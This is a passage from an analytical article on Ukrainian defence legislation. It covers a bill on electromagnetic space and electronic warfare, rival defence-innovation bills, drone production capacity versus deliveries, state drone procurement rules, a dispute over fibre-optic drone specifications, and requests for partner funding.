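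Yatsuk agreed that these concerns were valid but said purchasing and permits belonged in separate bills. Fedienko promised his working group would examine every proposal before the second reading and adopt as many as possible. These two answers do not quite match. If permits go into another bill, part of the General Staff's condition remains unmet, even if the group settles the definitions well.

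The military had another objection, which nobody raised at the meeting. The bill would let the armed forces use weapons when martial law is not in force to keep Ukraine's electromagnetic space inviolable, as they may already do for its airspace. In its comments to the Verkhovna Rada, the defence ministry says that this is impossible because electromagnetic space has no clear borders. In his written reply, Fedienko proposes measuring the strength of foreign signals at the state border, a method already used in international radio agreements.

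For a transmitter that radiates power P equally in all directions, the power crossing each square metre at distance d is

S = P / (4πd²)

A one-kilowatt transmitter 10 kilometres away produces about 0.8 microwatts per square metre, more than ten million times the strength of a GPS signal at the ground. Interference that strong is easy to measure, but it is harder to decide how much would justify force or count as a blockade, and the bill sets no threshold. The reply cites a Soviet precedent, in which Moscow treated excessive interference with its missile-warning radars at Sevastopol and Mukachevo as an act of aggression. That rule protected named radars in one frequency band, so it is a poor model for a law that covers the whole spectrum.

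### European terms and foreign laws

Parliament's digital transformation committee, where Fedienko had once served, advised against changing the law on electronic communications, which implements a 2018 European Union directive. In its opinion of 13 May 2025, published by the Verkhovna Rada, the committee wrote that the bill's terms did not match EU legislation. It warned that the mismatch could harm the EU's assessment of Ukraine's progress towards its obligations, and recommended putting military rules in the defence laws.

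Yatsuk called the criticism "not entirely correct". He said the bill would keep the European terms for radio and only add the rest of the spectrum, and that civilian EU documents naturally did not yet contain these military ideas. He addressed whether the terms conflict, but not the committee's simpler suggestion of moving the changes elsewhere. The defence ministry agreed that the electronic communications law did not extend beyond radio, but still wanted to define jammers there because they can affect civilians' equipment. Friz also noticed that the file contained no opinion from parliament's European integration committee, and the secretariat confirmed that none had arrived.

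She then asked which countries already had such a law. Fedienko looked through his notes and cited two US defence department strategies. Roman Kostenko, the committee's secretary, objected that Ukraine was passing a law, not a government strategy. Fedienko agreed that the 2020 American document was a strategy and turned to Yatsuk, who said that France and some other NATO members already had such laws. Friz asked whether that meant only France, and Yatsuk said yes.

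His own article does little to settle the matter. It lists communications laws in six NATO countries, but only the French entry describes a space for combat. That entry cites France's code on postal services and electronic communications and gives two military definitions, but does not indicate whether either appears in the code. They may come from military doctrine.

A lack of similar laws abroad weakens Fedienko's claim that the bill would bring Ukraine into line with its allies. It would not make a Ukrainian law wrong, since his constitutional argument does not rely on other countries. Parliament's legal experts had raised similar doubts in September 2025. In a letter to the committee's chairman, *Щодо висновку ГНЕУ до ЗП 13140*, Fedienko answered that their criticism rested on NATO documents more than ten years old. But the experts had also cited an EU military strategy from 2021 and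 an American one from 2022.

### Testing weapons for resilience

Fedir Venislavskyi supported the bill and asked for an amendment before the second reading that would require all new weapons to be tested for resistance to electromagnetic effects. He said that Ukraine now practically ignored the strict standards the Soviet arms industry had applied, and that this caused many of the problems members discussed in closed meetings. He gave no figures, but was almost certain that weapons were not being tested this way, though he did not know whether lower-level regulations required it.

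His reason was the prospect of a cheap weapon that could disable unprotected electronics. FPV drones depend on electronics, so he thought such a weapon could bring tanks and armoured vehicles back to the battlefield. Russia could use the same weapon against Ukrainian drones, so both sides have reason to protect their electronics.

A typical test exposes equipment to fields of known strength at one frequency after another and records when it fails. Away from the antenna, field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so a drone that tolerates twice the field can fly twice as close to the weapon. Jamming requires a different test because the pilot may lose control even if the drone's circuits survive, so a useful standard would have to cover both circuit damage and loss of control.

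Compulsory testing could also delay drones whose makers change the design every few weeks. Testing common parts, such as radio modules and flight controllers, would cause less delay than testing every new version, though it could miss faults in how a maker wires them together. Testing would also cost money. According to the explanatory note, the bill needs no public funding. The finance ministry agreed, but in its opinion to the Verkhovna Rada it asked the military to confirm that existing staff and budgets are enough. That assessment did not include a testing programme, and nobody at the meeting discussed how one would work.

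### The vote and the months since

All 13 Verkhovna Rada committee members who voted supported recommending that parliament accept the bill at first reading as a basis for further work. The draft conclusion prepared for the committee records that the security service and the staff of the National Security and Defense Council had no objections. The committee chose Fedienko to present the bill to the full parliament.

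The vote partly reflected confidence in Fedienko. When he acknowledged afterwards that the scientists' language might have been difficult, Kostenko replied that the members trusted him on this subject. Friz reminded him that the bill still had to pass the chamber and said her faction might need a separate presentation. Fedienko promised a version for ordinary readers that would keep the diagrams from American military doctrine.

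There is no known plenary vote on bill 13140 since then, so as of early December 2026 the bill appears to be still waiting for its first reading.

In November, the more immediate problem of where to put the jammers drew attention. Focus's *Військові отримають доступ до приватної власності* (2026) reports that a separate bill, 16210, would let the military install them on private land and the roofs of apartment blocks without the owners' consent. The state would give owners financial guarantees, according to 24 Kanal's *Рада пропонує розміщувати РЕБ на приватній землі* (2026). Fedienko defended the need for the law in Glavcom's *Чи можна відмовляти військовим?* (2026), saying that the military had come to his committee with the problem.

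## 2026: drone production, procurement and partner funding

On 25 June 2026 the national security committee debated who should choose the new weapons that the state pays to develop. Fedienko said almost nothing, according to the Verkhovna Rada transcript. He did not respond when his turn came to vote on the main bill. He reconnected after the secretary had announced that it had passed and voted in favour without giving a reason, raising the count from nine votes to ten. Before the meeting closed, he told colleagues that his subcommittee would meet in private the following Thursday to discuss electronic warfare.

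Fedienko has made no known public comment on drone output, state drone procurement or partner funding for drone production, but he has joined two parliamentary commissions whose work includes drone purchases. In May 2024 he joined a 15-member commission that was to examine the forces' need for drones, the state's orders and the distribution of drones to units, according to LB.ua's *Rada sets up Temporary Special Commission on fortifications, purchase of drones* (2024). He also sits on a commission of inquiry, created in March 2025, whose remit includes the purchase and supply of drones. According to its report, which the Verkhovna Rada published in May 2026, the commission examined more than 40 questions and heard 172 representatives of state bodies and other organisations, some of them in closed session. In its first six months it concentrated on fortifications, mobilisation and border crossings.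 The report's findings are collective and do not show Fedienko's own views.

### Two bills on defence innovation

The committee's chairman, Oleksandr Zavitnevych, and other members introduced Bill 15215, which Fedienko voted for. It would make the defence ministry responsible for innovation policy and let it choose a body to carry that policy out. The General Staff would collect problems from the front and organise trials. The bill would also widen the definition of defence procurement so that state buyers could pay for prototype tests, weapon modifications or research samples. A small drone maker could then sell the army a few experimental aircraft before it had a finished product.

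Fedir Venislavskyi's alternative bill, 15215-1, would create a separate state agency that answered to the government through the prime minister. According to the committee's draft conclusion, published by the Verkhovna Rada, the bill would also provide for a special fund, tax incentives for investors and "innovative defence forces". Venislavskyi said these forces would test prototypes in combat. An independent council of experts would assess each project before the state paid for it. His model was DARPA, the American agency that funds high-risk military research.

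He wanted the council because he thought the state was wasting money. He said the defence ministry had twice paid tens of millions to a private organisation for an electromagnetic device it could not build, although a specialised institute in Kharkiv was available. He also said some applicants for Brave1 funding had received tens of millions of hryvnias for a concept and then looked for someone to explain how to make it. He did not name the organisation or the applicants, so his examples are difficult to check.

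Oleksii Vyskub, the first deputy defence minister, replied that Ukraine's battlefield success depended on how fast new weapons reached the front and how fast industry could scale up their production. He said another agency would mean more bureaucracy. In written comments published by the Verkhovna Rada, his ministry added that the alternative bill would duplicate existing functions, lacked a financial justification and would transfer unfinished projects to new bodies within 12 months. It argued that a wartime reorganisation needed proof that the benefits outweighed a temporary loss of control.

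The transfer is a serious drawback, because a drone design can become obsolete well within a year. The argument about money is weaker, because the finance ministry also asked for costings for bill 15215, and the defence ministry itself thought the bill would require extra spending. Vyskub accepted part of Venislavskyi's complaint. He called the ministry's old ways of choosing development projects unacceptable and said it had drafted new rules for competitive selection. The remaining dispute was over whether the reviewers should be independent of the ministry that wanted the weapon.

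Other members had mixed views. Yehor Cherniev, a deputy chairman, liked the idea of a Ukrainian DARPA but wanted it to be as flexible as Brave1. Iryna Friz preferred a single combined bill and abstained. Yurii Zdebskyi said he trusted Fedorov's team at the ministry, but asked what would happen when other people replaced it. By 17 July Fedorov had left the ministry and signed a contract with a foundation, according to StatusPress's *Новий оборонний проєкт Федорова* (2026).

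The committee voted ten to one, with four abstentions, to recommend that parliament accept bill 15215 at first reading and reject the alternative. Zavitnevych promised to keep working on the text. Vyskub had argued for speed, but no plenary vote on either bill is known as of early December 2026.

### Capacity, output and deliveries

Officials usually describe the drone industry by how much it could make. In January 2026, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine put capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Could Produce 20 Million Drones and Thousands of Missiles Annually* reports that Deputy Defence Minister Mstyslav Banik told NATO lawmakers on 2 June that Ukraine could make up to 20 million drones a year if partners paid for them. The January figure covers only FPV drones, while Banik was speaking of drones in general and of what factories could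 do within several months of receiving the money, so the figures do not mean that capacity more than doubled in five months. Kostenko gave another figure, 10 million a year if the government orders them, in Ukrinform's *Kostenko*.

Ukraine's capacity to make weapons already exceeded its funding in 2024. In October of that year, DroneXL (2024) cited a report that the country's arms industry could make $20 billion worth of weapons a year, including 4 million drones, but the state could afford only $6 billion. OSW (2025), a Warsaw research centre, puts 2024 output at about 2.2 million drones of various types. Companies kept entering the industry despite the funding gap, and OSW counts 183 new aerospace firms in 2024 and another 107 in the first four months of 2025.

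A much-repeated claim about idle factories comes from an interview with Vadym Yunyk, who heads the manufacturers' association Tech Force in UA. The interview is headlined *Sixty percent of drone manufacturers' capacity is underutilized*, but Yunyk himself said that 60% of enterprises are not being used at all. If those enterprises are mostly small workshops, the share of idle capacity is lower. The interview is undated, but Yunyk was arguing for an end to the export ban, so it predates the government's opening of exports in July 2026. He also represents companies that want more orders. His figure is best read as a sign of a large surplus at that time, and it should not be subtracted from Banik's 20 million.

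Soldiers can receive far fewer drones than the published figures. In a hypothetical example, if buyers paid for 40% of the January capacity, and a tenth of the finished drones failed inspection or were still in storage at the end of the year, soldiers would receive 36% of that capacity.

| Measure | Calculation | FPV drones a year |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | What factories could build | 8,000,000 |
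| Output | 40% of capacity | 3,200,000 |
| Deliveries | 90% of output | 2,880,000 |

OSW estimates that a brigade needs about 2,500 FPV drones a month but uses only several hundred. At 30,000 a year per brigade, the deliveries in the example would meet the needs of 96 brigades, and full capacity would meet those of more than 260. On these numbers, the front could be short of drones even if there were enough factories.

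Early in 2026, the Defence Procurement Agency ordered a record number of multicopters, the small hovering aircraft that units use for scouting and dropping munitions. Fedorov promised the military at least twice as many as in the same months of the previous year. UNN reported that the number of drones actually delivered rose 17% from January to February.

A delivered drone may not be ready to use if it lacks munitions. In NV's *Ukraine facing shortage of ammunition for FPV drones* (2025), Kostenko complained that Ukraine was buying too few munitions for its FPV drones and wanted the state to order drones and munitions together.

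### How the state buys drones

The trial rules of March 2023, which had let private manufacturers grow, expired on 27 March 2025. To replace them, the government had added a procedure for Ukrainian-made drones and short-range jammers to resolution 1275, its general rules for wartime defence purchases, in December 2024. The procedure applies until martial law ends. State buyers can sign contracts directly with manufacturers, without the tenders that ordinary procurement law requires, and each buyer writes its own internal rules.

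StateWatch compared four of these buyers in early 2025. The Defence Procurement Agency's drone budget rose from 69.3 billion hryvnias in 2024 to 128 billion in 2025, while that of the State Service of Special Communications fell from 75 billion to 46.9 billion. All four, including the National Guard and the police, had a total of 178 billion hryvnias for 2025, up from 146 billion in 2024. The defence ministry was thus taking over most of the buying, as supporters of the 2024 stopgap law had intended. The ministry says that long-range drones accounted for 55% of more than 90 billion hryvnias in contracts for 2024 and 2025.

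Under the agency's procedure, the General Staff first lists what the forces need. The ministry approves the list and passes the relevant part to the agency. Agency staff then negotiate with manufacturers and have up to three working days to assess the offers. A board accepts or rejects the result by the next working day. The agency checks the chosen manufacturer's factory before signing a contract.

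StateWatch objects that the board votes on the assessment as a whole, so nobody is clearly responsible if a contract goes wrong. It points out that the special communications service spent more in 2024 without such a board. This is limited evidence, because the comparison covers budgets and procedures and does not show which buyer got better drones or paid less for them. StateWatch's other main criticism is more convincing. The rules did not require the list to include technical characteristics, so it was unclear who set them. StateWatch warns that this wastes time and makes it possible to tailor a specification to a favoured supplier.

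### The dispute over fibre-optic drones

Missing specifications are also the main issue in a dispute over the purchase of hundreds of thousands of fibre-optic FPV drones, worth tens of billions of hryvnias. The National Association of the Defence Industry of Ukraine (NAUDI) asked the ministry and the agency to rewrite the requirements. In *NAUDI has highlighted critical risks associated with procurement of fibre-optic FPV drones*, the association says the requirements omitted the cable's thickness, breaking strength and signal loss, as well as the drone's speed and take-off weight. NAUDI says the agency's representatives answered "None" when manufacturers asked which characteristics it would check on delivery.

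The cable matters because the pilot loses the drone if it breaks. NAUDI claims that in some models already in service more than half the cables do so. It wants the state to compare the cost of hitting a target instead of the price of a drone. In simplified form,

cost per hit = p / ((1 − b) × h)

where p is the price of one drone, b the share of drones whose cable breaks and h the chance of a hit when the cable holds. If a better cable reduces b from 50% to 10%, the share of drones that stay connected rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The army could then pay up to 1.8 times as much for each drone without spending more per hit.

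NAUDI's members may gain from stricter standards that exclude cheaper rivals, and the breakage rate is NAUDI's own figure. But buyers who choose by price and do not test the cable cannot check that figure.

Kostenko also raised quality control at the June committee meeting. He said a reform of the ministry's quality assurance service had only begun to work in January 2026, and he had heard that the ministry already wanted to replace the service with a civilian agency. Vyskub confirmed that Banik had drafted another reform, which Vyskub had not yet seen. Fedienko took no part in this exchange.

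### Uneven supply between brigades

On 30 June 2026 Fedorov, then still minister, acknowledged that some brigades were much better supplied with drones than others, which made operations hard to plan. DSnews's *Міноборони запроваджує нову програму забезпечення військових дронами* (2026) describes his remedy, a guaranteed minimum number of drones for each unit every month. Units would choose their drones in an online marketplace, DOT-Chain Defence, and receive a similar model if their choice was out of stock. The first deliveries, due in July, were to include radio-controlled and fibre-optic FPV drones, reconnaissance aircraft and bombers.

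The scheme promised manufacturers six to twelve months of predictable demand, which could matter as much as the total budget. A company that knows its orders for a year can buy parts in bulk and keep trained workers, instead of stopping and restarting production between contracts. The guarantee only works if the ministry has the money to honour it every month.

### What Ukraine asks of its partners

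Banik's speech to the NATO lawmakers was mainly a request for that money. He asked them to finance drone and missile production in Ukraine directly and to prioritise weapons that could reach the front in 2026. He also asked for Patriot missiles, long-range artillery shells and contributions to PURL, a programme through which allies pay for American weapons for Ukraine. He set a target of $60 billion in total support for the year. In return, he offered to test allied products in combat and share the data. Fedienko publicly supported one item on this list, air defence, in his September 2025 appeal to partners.

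Twenty million drones at $700 each, the price of a simple FPV drone in 2023, would cost $14 billion, more than three times what the four buyers had for drones in 2025. The true figure would be higher, because long-range drones cost far more. Banik's number therefore describes what Ukrainian factories could make with a very large increase in funding. Ukraine was already struggling to cover its other costs, and on 14 October 2026 its prime minister said the country was €30 billion short for the following year.

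In November 2025, Cherniev told the Verkhovna Rada website that Germany would probably add €3 billion to the €8.5 billion it had planned for Ukraine in 2026. He had been asking in Berlin for money for both Ukrainian production and American weapons, so not all of the money would have gone to drones.

Exports are another way to pay for idle factories. In spring 2025, Zelenskyy wanted to postpone exports until after the war (Межа, *Companies want to open arms exports, the state is against it*). But on 1 July 2026, the government approved a procedure for selling Ukrainian weapons to partner countries (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine approves mechanism for partner countries to procure Ukrainian weapons*). Ukraine also offers its experience with drones and jammers through the Drone Deal programme. Кукоба (2026), in *Drone Deal*, presents the programme as a sign that the country now has technology to offer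 as well as needs.

Yunyk argued that exports would not take drones away from the army, because the factories had spare capacity. This is persuasive for idle assembly lines, but less certain for scarce parts and experienced engineers, which both foreign and Ukrainian orders would need.

Ukraine depends on some foreign suppliers regardless of how much funding it has. In October 2026 SpaceX restricted Ukrainian forces' Starlink terminals without warning, which disrupted several important missions. The company then restored service for terminals moving at up to 160 kilometres an hour, and Fedorov said strike drones and interceptors should be able to fly again, DSnews reported on 14 October. But a propeller-driven Shahed flies at about 180 kilometres an hour, so an interceptor that needed Starlink throughout the chase could not catch one from behind without exceeding the limit. Fedorov said the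 next step was to remove the speed limit for Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments and armed forces.
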